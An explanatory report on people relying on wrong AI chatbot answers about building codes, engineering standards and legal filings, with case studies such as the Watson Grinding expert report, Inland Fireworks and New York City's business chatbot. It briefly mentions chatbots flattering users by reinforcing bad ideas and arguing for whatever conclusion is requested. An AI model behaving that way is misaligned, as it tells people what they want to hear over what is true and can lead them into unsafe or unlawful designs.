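# Overreliance on AI advice that conflicts with building codes and engineering standards

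## What makes a design comply with a code, and who decides?

Building codes are the legal rules for how people may build, such as how deep a footing must go, how warm the heating must keep a bedroom, and when a new house needs fire sprinklers. Codes rely heavily on engineering standards, which are more detailed technical documents. Permit applicants, contractors, engineers and city officials now ask AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about both, and some act on answers that contradict the rules. This is overreliance when a check available to them would have shown the error.

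It can take some work to establish that an answer contradicts the rules, because the right answer may depend on which town the building is in, when the owner applied for a permit, and how local officials interpret the ordinance. For example, neighbouring cities around Phoenix, Arizona, treat fire sprinklers in new houses differently.

### How a model code becomes law

Most American building rules start as text written by a private organization. One such organization, the International Code Council, publishes a family of codes and updates them every three years. The two most relevant here are the International Building Code and, for houses, the International Residential Code. Each is a model code, which binds no one until a government adopts it. A state or city usually adopts a code by reference, which means it passes a law that gives the code's title and edition and contains only the local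 changes. Anyone who wants to know the rule therefore has to read the model code together with the local changes, which delete or rewrite parts of it. Together they make up the adopted edition, the dated version that is law in that place.

Governments adopt new codes at very different speeds. The International Code Council had settled the content of its 2027 codes by August 2026, according to *2027 Building Codes Finalized* (2026) from NAHB, the American home builders' association. Printed copies are due in late January 2027, according to the listing for the Council's *2027 International Residential Code*, so the 2024 edition is still the newest in print. Many places use much older codes. In April 2026, the Council's *International Codes-Adoption by State* (2026) listed Wyoming as using the 2024 building code, Wisconsin the 2021 edition and West Virginia the 2018 edition, while American Samoa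 was using a different model code from 1964. The chart carries a warning that some jurisdictions never notify the Council of what they adopt.

Code editions also vary within a single metropolitan area. Phoenix put the 2024 residential code into force on August 1, 2025. The Town of Fountain Hills' *Adopted Codes* applies the 2024 codes to permit applications received from September 1, 2025, so applications for two identical houses filed a day apart could fall under different rules. According to Mesa's *Mesa Building Code*, the city had enforced the 2018 codes since February 2019 and was preparing to adopt the 2024 codes in January 2026.

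### One question, two towns

Section R309 of the 2024 International Residential Code requires an automatic sprinkler system in every new one- or two-family house. The designer may follow either a section in the code's plumbing chapters or NFPA 13D, a home sprinkler standard that the National Fire Protection Association introduced in 1975, as the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory notes. NFPA 13D is a referenced standard, meaning that the code makes it part of its requirements by citing it.

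The Arizona Legislature's *Mandated fire sprinklers in certain residences prohibited*, section 9-807 of the state's statutes, bars cities from requiring sprinklers in a detached house or a building with up to two dwellings. It exempts any local rule that a city adopted before December 31, 2009.

Scottsdale falls under the exception. According to the City of Scottsdale's *Residential Fire Sprinkler Systems*, a 1985 ordinance requires a full sprinkler system in every single-family home built after January 1, 1986. Tracing this requirement through the code takes several steps. The city's residential amendments (City of Scottsdale, 2022) adopt the 2021 edition but replace its sprinkler section with a reference to chapter 36 of the city code. The fire code amendments in that chapter (City of Scottsdale, 2022) replace the fire code's own sprinkler section with a reference to section 36-18. They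 also adopt the NFPA standards in the editions that were in effect on the day the city adopted the 2021 fire code, so a newer NFPA 13D does not automatically apply.

Neighboring Phoenix also has an old ordinance, named after Bret Tarver, a firefighter who died in 2001 fighting a fire in a building without sprinklers. The text in the City of Phoenix's *Bret Tarver Sprinkler Ordinance*, taken from the city's 2012 fire code, covers houses of more than 5,000 square feet, counting the garage and carport. The sentence that sets this limit could be read as applying it only to sheds and garages, but the next sentence explains how to measure the area of a house. The City of Phoenix's *Amendment to 2024 International Residential Code (IRC)* still refers builders to the ordinance.

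Scottsdale requires sprinklers in a new house of 3,000 square feet, including the garage, but Phoenix does not. An answer based only on the model code would therefore be wrong for Phoenix. Applying the state ban without its exception would give the wrong answer for Scottsdale. Section numbers can also mislead, because the sprinkler rule moved from R313 in the 2021 edition of the model code to R309 in the 2024 edition.

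### Whose reading counts

The authority having jurisdiction is the official or office with legal power to interpret and enforce a code. Its interpretation can change even when the text does not. In 2025 Phoenix noted in its residential amendment that a newer state law, section 9-462.13, was interpreted "at this time" as ruling out mandatory sprinklers for all townhouses and all buildings of up to four dwellings. By January 2026 the city was interpreting the law more narrowly. *Middle Housing Fire Sprinklers* (2026) exempts duplexes, triplexes, fourplexes and townhouses within a mile of the downtown zoning district, and up to 20% of new developments elsewhere. Everything else must follow the Tarver ordinance.

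An owner who disagrees with the office can appeal. In Chandler, another Phoenix suburb, the City of Chandler's *2024 Amendments to Chapter 29, Building Regulations* assigns appeals to a board of five people with construction experience, none of them city employees. An owner has 30 days to appeal a decision. The board interprets the code where the meaning of a word or phrase is in doubt, and it may refuse to hear someone who only wants a provision waived. The next step after the board is the courts. The design has to meet the official's reading of the code until the board or a court overturns it.

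### Fixed instructions and required results

Some rules prescribe exactly what to do. For example, Scottsdale requires footings at least 18 inches below undisturbed ground or engineered fill, which anyone with a tape measure can check. Other rules, called performance rules, set a result and leave the method open. Scottsdale's heating rule requires a system that can hold 68°F in every habitable room when it is 34°F outside. To check whether a house meets it, someone has to calculate how much heat the building loses and compare that with what the equipment can deliver.

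The line between them is not strict, since many prescriptive rules allow alternatives. Scottsdale will accept a certified soils report from a registered design professional in place of its footing-size rules. Chandler's board may approve an unlisted material or method if it finds the alternative at least equal in strength, fire resistance, safety and several other respects. A design can depart from a prescriptive rule and still comply if a qualified person has done the analysis and the authority has accepted it.

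In England, the law sets required results, which the Building Regulations 2010 state as functional requirements. The government's Approved Documents give guidance on meeting these requirements in common situations, but an applicant may propose another way. British Standards are voluntary. According to official guidance quoted in Specification Online's *Build UK clarifies the latest position for fire safety* (2025), work that follows an Approved Document is likely to conform with the regulations, and following other guidance does not bring the same legal protection.

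A regulator may still accept an older edition of a standard after a new one has replaced it. In November 2024 the British standards body published a new version of BS 9991, its standard for fire safety in residential buildings, and declared the 2015 version superseded. The Approved Document on fire safety still cited the 2015 version. The Building Safety Regulator, which controls work on England's "higher-risk" buildings (mostly tall blocks of flats), confirmed that applicants could use either version until further notice. An AI answer that the 2015 version was out of date would have been correct but misleading, because the regulator still accepted it.

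### From application to occupancy

A permit is the authority's permission to start work. Seattle's procedure, described in the City of Seattle's *Can AI speed construction permitting in Seattle?*, is fairly typical. The applicant, who may be the owner, a developer or someone acting for them, submits forms, documents and technical drawings. City staff first screen the package, mainly to check that all the necessary documents are there and filled in. In plan review, several teams then compare the design with the land-use code, the residential code and other building codes. The plan reviewer approves the design or returns it with corrections, and the applicant revises and resubmits. Each round adds a month or more. Once every team has approved, the applicant pays the fees and the city issues the permit.

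In England, the Building Safety Regulator applies a tighter legal test to higher-risk buildings. According to its *Criteria for validating, approving or rejecting building control applications*, it must approve an application unless there are specified grounds for rejection, such as too little detail to judge compliance or a design that would break the regulations. It can approve with requirements if the missing information is minor, clearly defined and no threat to life safety. An applicant who fails twice to supply what the regulator asks for should expect a rejection.

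A design that does not meet the code is still in violation even if a reviewer approves it and a permit is issued. The Phoenix Fire Department's *Phoenix Fire Code / 2024 IFC Adopted Amendment Packet* (2026) states that a permit gives no authority to violate the code and that the fire official may revoke a permit the department issued in error.

City inspectors then visit at set stages to look at the work itself. For some systems, the Phoenix official can also require a special inspector, a qualified specialist whom the owner's side employs. The special inspector reports to the official and to the engineer or architect of record, but takes any discrepancy first to the contractor for correction. When the work is finished, the special inspector signs a statement on whether it matches the approved plans and specifications, which is a narrower question than whether it meets the code. If the approved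 drawings contain an error and the contractor follows them, a special inspector who does this job correctly may have nothing to report.

If an inspector finds work that violates the code, the building official can stop it. In Chandler, the order must give the reason and the conditions for resuming. The last step is approval to use the building. Phoenix bars anyone from occupying a building until inspections show that it meets the applicable provisions, though the city can issue a temporary certificate for part of the building. In Chandler, a certificate of completion closes out permitted work but does not by itself allow anyone to move in.

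### What a seal certifies

The engineer of record is the licensed engineer who seals a design and, by doing so, accepts professional responsibility for it. The seal is a physical or digital stamp that goes on drawings, calculations and reports with the engineer's signature. State laws differ in their wording, but in substance the engineer also certifies having prepared the work or having had responsible charge of it, which means direct control and personal supervision of the work before sealing. An engineer who only stamps a stranger's finished drawing has generally broken the licensing rules, even if every number on it is right.

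An engineer's seal does not guarantee that a design is free of error, and a plan reviewer can still send a sealed drawing back. Reviewers do rely on the seal, though, because they seldom have time to redo the engineer's calculations. Some permit drawings have no seal. Many ordinary houses are built from the code's prescriptive tables without an engineer. Scottsdale accepts sprinkler plans with either a registrant's seal or the review certification of a senior technician, who must hold at least a level III certificate in sprinkler layout from the national certification institute, NICET.

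### Where AI comes in

A language model is an AI system trained to predict text, and it writes a chatbot's answers. A hallucination is a statement generated by the model that has no basis in fact or source, such as a reference to a code section that does not exist. A common remedy is retrieval, in which software finds passages in a collection of documents and gives them to the model to base its answer on. Retrieval helps only to the extent that the collection holds the right documents, which for a house in Scottsdale include the city's amendments as well as the model building code.

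Automation bias is people's tendency to follow a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence, or to stop searching once they have a suggestion. It may lead to overreliance, in which a person accepts a wrong output that an available check would have exposed.

Suppose that someone planning a 3,000-square-foot house in Scottsdale asks a chatbot whether Arizona cities can require home sprinklers. The chatbot says no, correctly citing section 9-807, and the owner leaves sprinklers off the drawings. The statute is real, so the chatbot did not hallucinate a source, but its answer omits an exception that applies to Scottsdale. The owner relied too much on that answer, since reading either the statute or the city's web page, which gives the rule in one sentence, would have taken a few minutes.

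Suppose a builder planning a fourplex several miles from downtown Phoenix in the autumn of 2025 asked a chatbot about sprinklers, and it answered that state law ruled out requiring them. The builder then checked the city's adopted amendment, which had the same interpretation. In January 2026 the city narrowed that interpretation, so the fourplex may now need sprinklers even though the builder used the chatbot reasonably. The amendment warned that the law might be altered or clarified, so a very cautious builder would have called the city, but a call that autumn would presumably have brought the same answer.

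Real cases will often fall between these two, because what counts as within reach depends on who is asking. An engineer can open NFPA 13D and check a sprinkler layout against it. A homeowner may not know that the standard exists, which would make accepting the same wrong answer much more excusable. The term also leaves out people who never check and happen to receive a correct answer. Their habits are no better than the Scottsdale owner's, but they go unnoticed because no error follows.

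## Which cases of reliance on wrong AI advice are documented?

Documenting a case of overreliance requires evidence that an AI system gave a wrong answer and that a person acted on it. Most of the well-known cases have good evidence for only one of these. New York City's business chatbot told employers they could do things that the law forbids, but it is not clear that any business took the advice. An engineer in Houston used ChatGPT to write much of an expert report about a fatal explosion, but the trial was about a company's negligence, not whether ChatGPT had misread a code. The clearest case with evidence for both is an Australian fireworks company that lost its chance to challenge a safety regulator after ChatGPT gave it a wrong email address.

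None of these cases involves a building permit. The evidence on permits is mostly anecdotal, as one might expect given how permit offices work.

### At the permit counter

People who work with codes for a living have tried chatbots and complained about them. In *We Are Becoming Relevant*, a thread on The Building Code Forum, one member wrote that chatbots could not yet distinguish between regions or code editions, and could not work out which requirements applied to a particular project. The same member thought they might be generally reliable on single-family houses under the International Residential Code, if no special energy code or form-based zoning applied (zoning that mainly controls a building's shape and position instead of its use).

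Even that exception looks generous, given how differently Scottsdale and Phoenix treat sprinklers in an ordinary detached house.

Another member found chatbots unreliable even with text that the user had pasted in. This member also noticed that after one correction went wrong, more corrections made things worse, and stopped after two attempts. Someone else wrote that models trained to please their users "may reinforce really bad ideas". This could happen to an owner who wants to leave out sprinklers and words the question to favor that answer.

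These remarks are weak evidence. Nobody in the thread names a project or quotes a question along with the chatbot's answer, so a reader cannot check whether the chatbot or the member misread the code. The comment about flattery quotes a magazine article on an episode from spring 2025, so the members were probably using much weaker models than today's. They were also describing mistakes they had noticed, whereas overreliance happens when the user misses the mistake.

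Better evidence would be hard to collect, because a permit file can show an error without showing that it came from AI. Suppose a contractor in Scottsdale asks a chatbot how deep a footing must be, gets an answer of 12 inches instead of the required 18, and draws it that way. The plan reviewer writes a correction, the contractor redraws the footing, and the file shows only the error and its correction. The reviewer has no particular reason to ask where the 12 inches came from, and the contractor has no reason to volunteer it. An out-of-date code book or a habit from a job in another town would have led to the same drawing and correction.

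If the reviewer misses the error, there is even less evidence of it, because the city has approved the drawing. The mistake may go unnoticed until an inspector, a later buyer or a structural problem reveals it. By then the contractor may have deleted or forgotten the chat.

Officials will never correct some wrong AI advice because the resulting design still complies with the code. For example, a chatbot might tell the owner of a 3,000-square-foot house in Phoenix that the house must have sprinklers. The owner would pay for a system that the city does not require, but officials would have no reason to object. Anyone counting AI errors from permit files would miss these cases.

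The few named permit cases are a poor guide to how often applicants rely on wrong AI answers. Reliance is easier to document in lawsuits, because lawyers can demand the chat records.

### The Watson Grinding report

On January 24, 2020, propylene, a flammable gas, exploded inside the Watson Grinding and Manufacturing plant in northwest Houston. The blast killed three people, two of them employees, and damaged homes across the neighborhood. Koebler (2026), in *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault*, reports that it destroyed roughly 200 homes.

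The U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board traced the propylene to a badly crimped rubber welding hose in poor condition. The hose came loose, and the gas built up inside the building and ignited when an employee switched on the lights. Jones (2025) reported in *Jury awarded $118 million in damages to 7 victims* that the plant's gas detection system should have warned people but never sounded.

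Watson Grinding declared bankruptcy soon after the explosion. Insurance companies later settled claims for $52 million, according to lawyers quoted in *Jury awards $38 million to 5 victims* (Jones, 2025). Victims also sued 3M, which was responsible for maintaining the gas detectors, alleging that it had not serviced them properly. 3M replied that Watson Grinding's negligence had caused the explosion.

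To support that defense, 3M hired Josh Autenrieth of Knighthawk Engineering as an expert witness. Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report*, the fullest public account of what he did, describes a 30-page report for which he charged $475 an hour and $90,000 in total, equivalent to about 190 hours.

The use of ChatGPT came out during discovery, the required exchange of evidence before a trial. During Autenrieth's deposition (sworn questioning outside the courtroom), a lawyer for the victims noticed that a five-page document called a "citation overlay" looked as if an AI system had written it. The lawyers paused the deposition for three hours while Autenrieth collected his ChatGPT logs, and he came back with 350 pages of conversations.

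Autenrieth had asked ChatGPT to help "create an exceptional expert witness report defending the standard of care at 3M" and told it to "show how 3M is 0% at fault" for the blast. Courts judge negligence against the standard of care, which is the skill and caution that a reasonable member of a profession would use. He also uploaded pictures of gas detectors and asked, "what am I looking at?"

The evidence for the prompts is stronger than for the figures. Koebler worked from court transcripts, deposition documents and discovery records, and linked to the prompts. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* also reported that the expert had used ChatGPT to help create his report. The hourly rate and the page counts come from Plagiarism Today, a blog whose author also works as an expert witness and was commenting on other people's coverage. Irish Legal News' *US: Expert witness'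 exposed ChatGPT prompts highlight risk of AI use* gives the same $90,000 total.

Accounts also differ on how much of the report ChatGPT wrote. Irish Legal News quotes an estimate of 85 to 90 percent, while Koebler refers only to "significant portions".

3M tried to disqualify its own expert, Autenrieth, after the logs were disclosed. The victims' lawyers then called him to the stand themselves, which is unusual, so that he would have to explain to the jury how he had used AI. Plagiarism Today says 3M was probably taken by surprise, and leaves open whether 3M's contract with Autenrieth restricted the use of AI.

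The trial ended on August 10, 2026. The jury found 3M 30% responsible and awarded $61.5 million to 24 survivors, according to *Harris County Jury Awards $61.5 Million to Survivors of Watson Grinding Explosion* (2026), a press release from the victims' law firm, Arnold & Itkin. A legal press headline gives a slightly higher total of $62.3 million (Casady, *Jury Finds 3M Partially Responsible for Fatal 2020 Explosion, Awards $62.3M*, 2026). According to Arnold & Itkin, the jury found that 3M had failed to inspect the gas detection system properly. 3M still denies responsibility and plans to appeal.

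It is hard to say whether the ChatGPT report caused 3M to lose the case, because other trials over the same explosion had different outcomes. In June 2025, a jury awarded $37.9 million to five victims in a case against 3M and another company that had worked on the detectors. In November 2025, a different jury awarded $118 million to seven victims. In May 2026, in a trial brought by business owners, another jury took less than five hours to clear 3M unanimously and blame Watson Grinding alone (Casady, 2026, *3M Cleared in Houston Explosion Trial*).

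Juries had disagreed about 3M before anyone published the prompts. The August jury was also divided, and sent the judge four notes saying it was deadlocked 9 to 3. The prompts cannot have helped 3M, but the other verdicts show that juries could decide for or against the company without them.

The case is good evidence of reliance and bias, but it does not prove a code violation. The jury had to decide whether 3M was negligent, and it could do that without deciding whether ChatGPT had described any standard correctly.

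The prompts are troubling because they left little room for an unwelcome answer. Autenrieth asked ChatGPT to show that 3M was 0% at fault, and a language model will usually argue for whatever conclusion the user requests. If he had asked whether 3M's inspections met the standard of care, ChatGPT could have answered that they did not. An argument produced on request is almost no evidence of who was at fault, even if every sentence in it is accurate.

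A more charitable reading is that Autenrieth had already reached his opinion by ordinary engineering work and used ChatGPT only to write it up. The question about the pictures fits poorly with this, since the detectors were at the center of the case. But people also ask chatbots questions they already know the answer to, or want help identifying one part in a photograph, and we can't tell from a single prompt which explanation is right.

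### Other reports and filings

In a product liability case in New York, a court found that an expert had consulted ChatGPT without relying on it to form his opinion. He had written a report on how a manufacturer should attach the head of an axe to its handle, then asked ChatGPT the same question and got an answer that agreed with his. Winston & Strawn's *EDNY Allows Experts Use of ChatGPT to Confirm Alternative Design* describes how the other side tried to have his testimony excluded for this. The court refused because he had based the report on decades of engineering and manufacturing experience.

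That expert had formed his opinion before ChatGPT answered, so a wrong answer could not have shaped the report. However, an answer that agrees with a finished opinion is a weak test of it.

In a Utah case, an expert was to give an opinion on whether an anesthesia practice had lawfully billed the government's health programs for certain charges. According to Willkie's *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions to Exclusion* (2025), he had ChatGPT generate his report, did not verify it, and did not tell the side that had hired him, which learned of it only at his deposition. The article describes the report as full of hallucinations, so the case shows both a wrong output and a professional who passed it on.

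A labor case shows the same reliance on AI in a routine submission to a state agency, which makes it closer to a permit application. A company called Autofit had to explain to a Texas agency why it had dismissed an employee named Melendez. Its answer referred to "shared pay details", which was damaging because federal labor law generally protects employees who discuss their pay with each other. Parsons Behle's *It Wasn't Me, It Was ChatGPT Doesn't Fly* recounts that the company first argued that the phrase meant looking at other employees' commission data and passing it on, and that its witness then testified that ChatGPT had written the sentence without any input from the company.

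The witness had used ChatGPT to sound professional and had pasted its output into the form. She could not remember whether she had read it, and she assumed that someone else would fix any errors later. The judge was not persuaded and treated the company's answers to the agency as evidence of why it had dismissed Melendez.

It is uncertain whether ChatGPT made a mistake here. It invented an unlawful reason for the dismissal if the witness was right, but only reworded the company's real reason if she was wrong. Either way, the company had committed itself to a statement that nobody may have read. A contractor who submits unchecked drawings, expecting the plan reviewer to catch any problem, is making the same assumption as the Autofit witness.

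### Inland Fireworks

Inland Fireworks is a small business in Parkes, New South Wales. SafeWork NSW, the state's workplace safety regulator, issued notices seizing $80,000 worth of fireworks the company had imported. The company could ask the state's Industrial Relations Commission, a tribunal, to review the notices, but had to apply by a deadline.

Bureau of AI's *ChatGPT gave Inland Fireworks a wrong email address*, an entry in an online register of AI incidents, reports that the company asked ChatGPT how to lodge an application with a tribunal. ChatGPT gave it a nonexistent email address for the tribunal. The company sent its application there on December 3, a day before the deadline, and received no notice that delivery had failed. The year was presumably 2025, because the first press report appeared on December 2, 2026.

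Inland Fireworks asked the tribunal to treat the application as valid or allow more time. Commissioner Julian Arndt refused both. He called the case a fairly straightforward demonstration of the risk of relying on a chatbot "without sufficient verification of the information provided by it". The company stands to lose the fireworks and pay for their destruction, at an estimated cost of more than $100,000.

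The entry is a secondary source based on a single news report, but it quotes the commissioner on the key point. The case it describes is also the closest match to the definition of overreliance, because the answer was false, the company acted on it, and anyone could have checked the address on the tribunal's website in about a minute.

ChatGPT supplied the wrong address, but the company also made mistakes. It chose not to check the address, left the filing until a day before the deadline, and did not ask the tribunal to confirm receipt. A phone call the next morning might have saved the application. The register lists the case under "AI acted on its own", which is an odd category for it because the chatbot only answered a question and the company sent the email.

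Inland Fireworks lost on procedure, so the tribunal did not need to decide whether SafeWork NSW was right to seize the fireworks. Building appeals have deadlines too, such as Chandler's 30-day limit. An owner who is right about the code could lose the chance to prove it by following wrong AI advice about where or how to file.

In another Australian tribunal case, reported by HR Leader, a man named Deysel filed an employment claim after the 21-day time limit. He had used ChatGPT to prepare the application and included an extract from its advice. Deputy President Slevin observed that the application did not address what the law required Deysel to show. ChatGPT may have encouraged him to bring a weak claim by giving him poor advice about his chances, but nothing in this account suggests that it caused the delay.

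### New York City's business chatbot

In October 2023, New York City launched a chatbot on its website, built on Microsoft's Azure AI services, to help small businesses understand the city's rules. In March 2024, the news site The Markup reported that the chatbot was giving unlawful advice. Even a business owner who distrusts ChatGPT might reasonably trust a chatbot on the city's own website.

The chatbot was still giving businesses wrong legal advice days later, according to *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law* (Offenhartz, 2024). On April 3, 2024, it wrongly indicated that an employer could legally fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment, not disclosing a pregnancy or refusing to cut dreadlocks. It also wrongly claimed that, under city rules, businesses could put their trash in black garbage bags and did not have to compost. It advised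 that a restaurant could serve cheese a rat had bitten, after assessing the damage and informing the customers.

The evidence that the chatbot was wrong is strong. Reporters published its answers to their questions, and the mayor, Eric Adams, acknowledged that it was "wrong in some areas". Evidence of reliance is missing, because Offenhartz does not identify a business that followed the advice and got into trouble. By contrast, the same article mentions that a court ordered Air Canada to refund a customer after the airline's chatbot misstated its refund policy. That customer had lost money and had a reason to complain.

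City officials left the chatbot online despite its false statements. The site warned that answers might be incorrect, and the city strengthened a notice that they were not legal advice. Adams argued that letting users find the problems was a normal part of introducing new technology. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, called that approach "reckless and irresponsible".

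Stoyanovich's argument is stronger, at least for a tool that gives legal information. Users can help find a program's faults if they can see when it fails. A shop owner who asks whether composting is compulsory, and is wrongly told that it is not, usually cannot tell that the answer is wrong. Jevin West of the University of Washington pointed out that people also place a different level of trust in a government source.

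The same problem would arise if a building department offered its own chatbot. The department is the authority having jurisdiction, so an applicant could easily mistake the chatbot's answer for the official interpretation of the code. If a notice said the answers were not legal advice, the applicant probably could not hold the department to them. Los Angeles's chatbots were more limited at the time. They did not use language models, and they answered from material the city closely curated.

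### The Kingsland ordinances

The city manager of Kingsland, Georgia, used ChatGPT to write building standards for data centers. Lee Spell has managed the city of about 20,000 people since 2014. Late in 2025 he heard talk of a possible data center there. Kingsland had no standards for such buildings, and Spell wanted some that covered their energy use, water use and effect on the environment.

He found regulations proposed in DeKalb County, which includes part of Atlanta. On December 23, 2025, he told ChatGPT, "Rewrite this as a new ordinance," an instruction that became the title of Steven Hsieh's investigation for Transformer. ChatGPT produced a draft in under a minute. It then wrote and edited most of the final document, including the standards for water and noise and the rules for testing generators. Less than three months later, the city council passed the ordinance 3 to 0, with one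 member absent. Before the vote, a council member praised the work and said they did not know who had put it together.

The evidence comes from public records. Hsieh sent more than 150 requests to more than 120 local governments for chatbot sessions that officials had used in making laws. Some refused, and a handful sent screenshots of a few chats. Spell handed over all 1,974 sessions from his free ChatGPT account, dating from November 2023 to September 2026. Transformer found that much of the language in other recent Kingsland ordinances probably came from ChatGPT too.

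These records show who wrote the ordinance, but they don't prove that it is bad or that it conflicts with any other law. Spell started from another county's text, as city officials commonly do, and the elected council had the chance to read the result before voting. A lawyer adapting the DeKalb proposal by hand might have written something similar.

The draft may not have been adapted to Kingsland carefully enough. Mila Gascó-Hernández, who studies local governments' use of AI at the University at Albany, told Hsieh that public employees were using AI output without reviewing it or fitting it to their local context. She was speaking of local governments in general, but a noise limit or generator rule drafted for a county on the edge of Atlanta may not suit a small city elsewhere in the state. A council member who doesn't know how the rule was drafted has less reason to ask whether it does.

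Mistakes of this kind would be harder to catch than a chatbot's wrong answer to an applicant. Once the council has voted, ChatGPT's wording is the law in Kingsland, so a builder can't find the mistake by checking the ordinance. The ordinance could then conflict only with a higher law, as most cities' sprinkler rules do in Arizona, where a state statute overrides them. Someone would have to compare the ordinance with state law to find the conflict.

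Spell also drew attention for asking ChatGPT to "reword this [email] without sound like we broke the law". That request concerns something officials had already done or feared they had done, so it bears on the city's own conduct and isn't evidence that ChatGPT gave bad advice.

### How these cases came to light

In almost every case, someone other than the user exposed the problem. Opposing lawyers found the citation overlay. Reporters questioned the New York chatbot and asked for Spell's chats. Inland Fireworks had to explain to a tribunal why its application had not arrived. The exceptions are the forum members, who found the errors while testing chatbots.

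This affects which cases the public hears about. Waiting three hours for chat logs can be worthwhile in a lawsuit over a fatal explosion, but not over a $2,000 correction to house plans. Disputes that reach a court or a newspaper are larger and more embarrassing than the average mistake, and they involve an opponent with a reason to investigate. People who asked a chatbot about a code and received a correct answer do not appear in the records.

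Public registers of AI incidents are subject to the same selection. The AI Incident Database lists Watson Grinding as incident 1645 based on one report, Koebler's article. Bureau of AI finds its incidents through news feeds and warns that its records reflect only what people have disclosed. A mistake that no journalist has written about is unlikely to enter either register, so counting their entries would measure press coverage more than reliance on AI.

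Nearly all of these cases involve ChatGPT, perhaps only because it is the most widely used AI system. Showing whether it is worse than other systems would require comparing them on the same questions.

Hsieh's method might work for building departments covered by public records laws. A reporter could request plan reviewers' chats with AI systems about the code and compare the answers with the corrections the reviewers issued. Applicants' chats would mostly be unavailable unless somebody sued, because they are in private accounts.

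## Why does a plausible AI answer conflict with the code?

An AI answer about a building code can be wrong in at least seven ways. It may use the wrong edition, omit a local amendment, leave out an exception or cross-reference, cite a section that does not exist, or contain errors in arithmetic or units. It may also depend on a fact about the project that the chatbot never asked for, or simply match what the user hoped to hear.

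A user can catch a false statement by looking it up, but an incomplete answer is harder to catch because everything in it may be true. For example, a true but incomplete answer about the rule on bedroom windows can lead to a violation.

### A window that meets both minimums

The International Residential Code requires an emergency escape and rescue opening, usually a window, in every bedroom. Fine Homebuilding's *Common Building-Code Violations* explains that occupants must be able to escape through it and a firefighter in full gear must be able to climb in. The opening must be at least 20 inches wide and 24 inches high, with an area of at least 5.7 square feet. These figures apply to the net clear opening, the free space when someone opens the window normally from inside, so the frame has to be larger.

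A homeowner asks how big a bedroom window must be, and a chatbot answers that it must open at least 20 inches wide and 24 inches high. The owner buys a window with exactly that opening. Its area is about 3.3 square feet, but the code requires 5.7. Both numbers in the answer were correct, but the answer left out the minimum area.

The opening must have an area of at least 820.8 square inches, so one that is 24 inches high has to be 34.2 inches wide, and one that is 20 inches wide has to be about 41 inches high. The City of Ankeny, Iowa, lists such pairs in its *Residential Guidelines for Emergency Escape and Rescue Windows*. The minimum height and width only limit the shape of the opening. Without them, the rule would allow a slot 12 inches wide and 70 inches high, which nobody could climb through.

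People also make this mistake without AI. Fine Homebuilding describes it, and *Emergency escape and rescue openings*, a handout from the City of Aberdeen, Washington, warns that a 20-by-24-inch opening is too small. The handout puts that warning next to the minimums, whereas a chatbot may give only the minimums.

Aberdeen's handout uses the 2021 edition of the code. The 2024 edition has the same figures, according to Jaspector's *What size egress window does IRC 2024 require for basement bedrooms?*, an unofficial web page. However, Jaspector cites the rule as section R310, its number in earlier editions, while the International Code Council's *2024 IRC Study Companion* lists it as R319.

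### Old numbers and local changes

The section number changed because the publisher rearranged the chapter, as the International Code Council (2025) notes in its guide to the new edition. A chatbot that learned mainly from older text may therefore give a correct rule with an outdated number. For example, the sprinkler rule was R313 in the 2021 edition, but R313 covers ceiling heights in the 2024 edition. A builder who looks up R313 in the newer edition might conclude that the chatbot invented the reference, even though the reference would be correct in a town that still uses the 2021 code.

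An AI answer can also conflict with the code by relying on a standard that is too new. The 2018 International Building Code refers to ten steel and aluminum standards from ASTM, a private standards organization. ASTM has since updated nine of them, but the older versions are still the law wherever the 2018 code applies. A chatbot that searches for the latest version of one of those nine, which is normally sensible, would get the wrong text for a building covered by the 2018 code.

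Even a copy of the right edition of a code can be out of date. According to the State of Oregon's *2023 Oregon Residential Specialty Code Amendments* (2024), the state changed its rule on escape openings partway through the edition, on October 1, 2024, by replacing the new model wording with the wording of its 2021 code. A copy of the 2023 code from before that date therefore contains the wrong rule.

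Local amendments can change the rules for replacement windows. The City of Boise (2022) exempts some of them from the size and sill-height rules, on certain conditions, so an owner there may be able to replace an old, undersized bedroom window with one that would be too small for a new house. An owner in Washington State could not rely on the same section of the model code, because the Washington State Legislature's *WAC 51-51-03100* (2024) does not adopt it. A chatbot that answers from the model code alone would give both owners the same answer.

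### Exceptions and definitions

The 5.7-square-foot rule has an exception for what the code calls a grade floor opening, which needs only 5 square feet. At 24 inches high, such an opening can be 30 inches wide instead of 34.2. The exception depends on a separate definition, which in the older edition reproduced by Madison County, Alabama, requires the sill to be no more than 44 inches above or below the adjacent ground.

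The number 44 also appears in another part of the rule, which limits the sill to 44 inches above the bedroom floor, whereas the exception measures from the ground outside. A chatbot that confuses the two could apply the exception to an upstairs bedroom, because nearly every upstairs window has a sill within 44 inches of the floor. The owner would then install a window that is too small. If the chatbot left out the exception, the owner of a ground-floor bedroom might pay to enlarge a window that already complies.

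### Invented sections

A chatbot may give the correct minimum opening for an emergency escape window, 5.7 square feet, and cite a section number that doesn't exist in any edition of the code. A window built to that figure would still comply, but a plan reviewer could not find the cited section, and a careful user might wrongly reject the figure because the citation is false.

A plausible AI answer can conflict with the building code partly because of how developers train models. Shi, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems*, studied models that turn Singapore's building rules into computer code. They cite earlier research showing that training a model on example answers can teach it to always produce an answer, even when it lacks the necessary knowledge. Training can also reduce the problem. When they added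 a stage that rewarded the model for matching the structure of programs that people had written and tested, its output became closer to those programs.

### Arithmetic and units

*Calculation models*, guidance from Britain's Institution of Structural Engineers, lists common errors in language models' calculations. The models make arithmetic mistakes, especially in calculations with many steps. They also invent formulas and clauses, and misapply units or mix inconsistent dimensions. Their wrong answers sound confident.

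GPT-4, an OpenAI model, wrote this list when someone asked how reliable language models are at calculation. The Institution checked the list in June 2025, when GPT-4 was already an old model, and engineers found it accurate. The list does not show how common each error is.

A unit error could easily hide the problem with the 20-by-24-inch window. If a model converts square feet to square inches by multiplying by 12 instead of 144, it gets a requirement of about 68 square inches, which the 480-square-inch opening far exceeds.

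Rounding causes smaller errors. A table in Build Construct's *Emergency Escape and Rescue Openings*, an unofficial guide, lists an opening of 24 by 34 inches as compliant. Its area is 816 square inches, or 5.67 square feet, which rounds to the required 5.7 but is nearly 5 square inches too small. Ankeny's official table also rounds, listing an opening of 20 by 41 inches, which is 820 square inches instead of 820.8. A builder in Ankeny can presumably rely on the city's table, but Build Construct's table gives a builder elsewhere no such protection.

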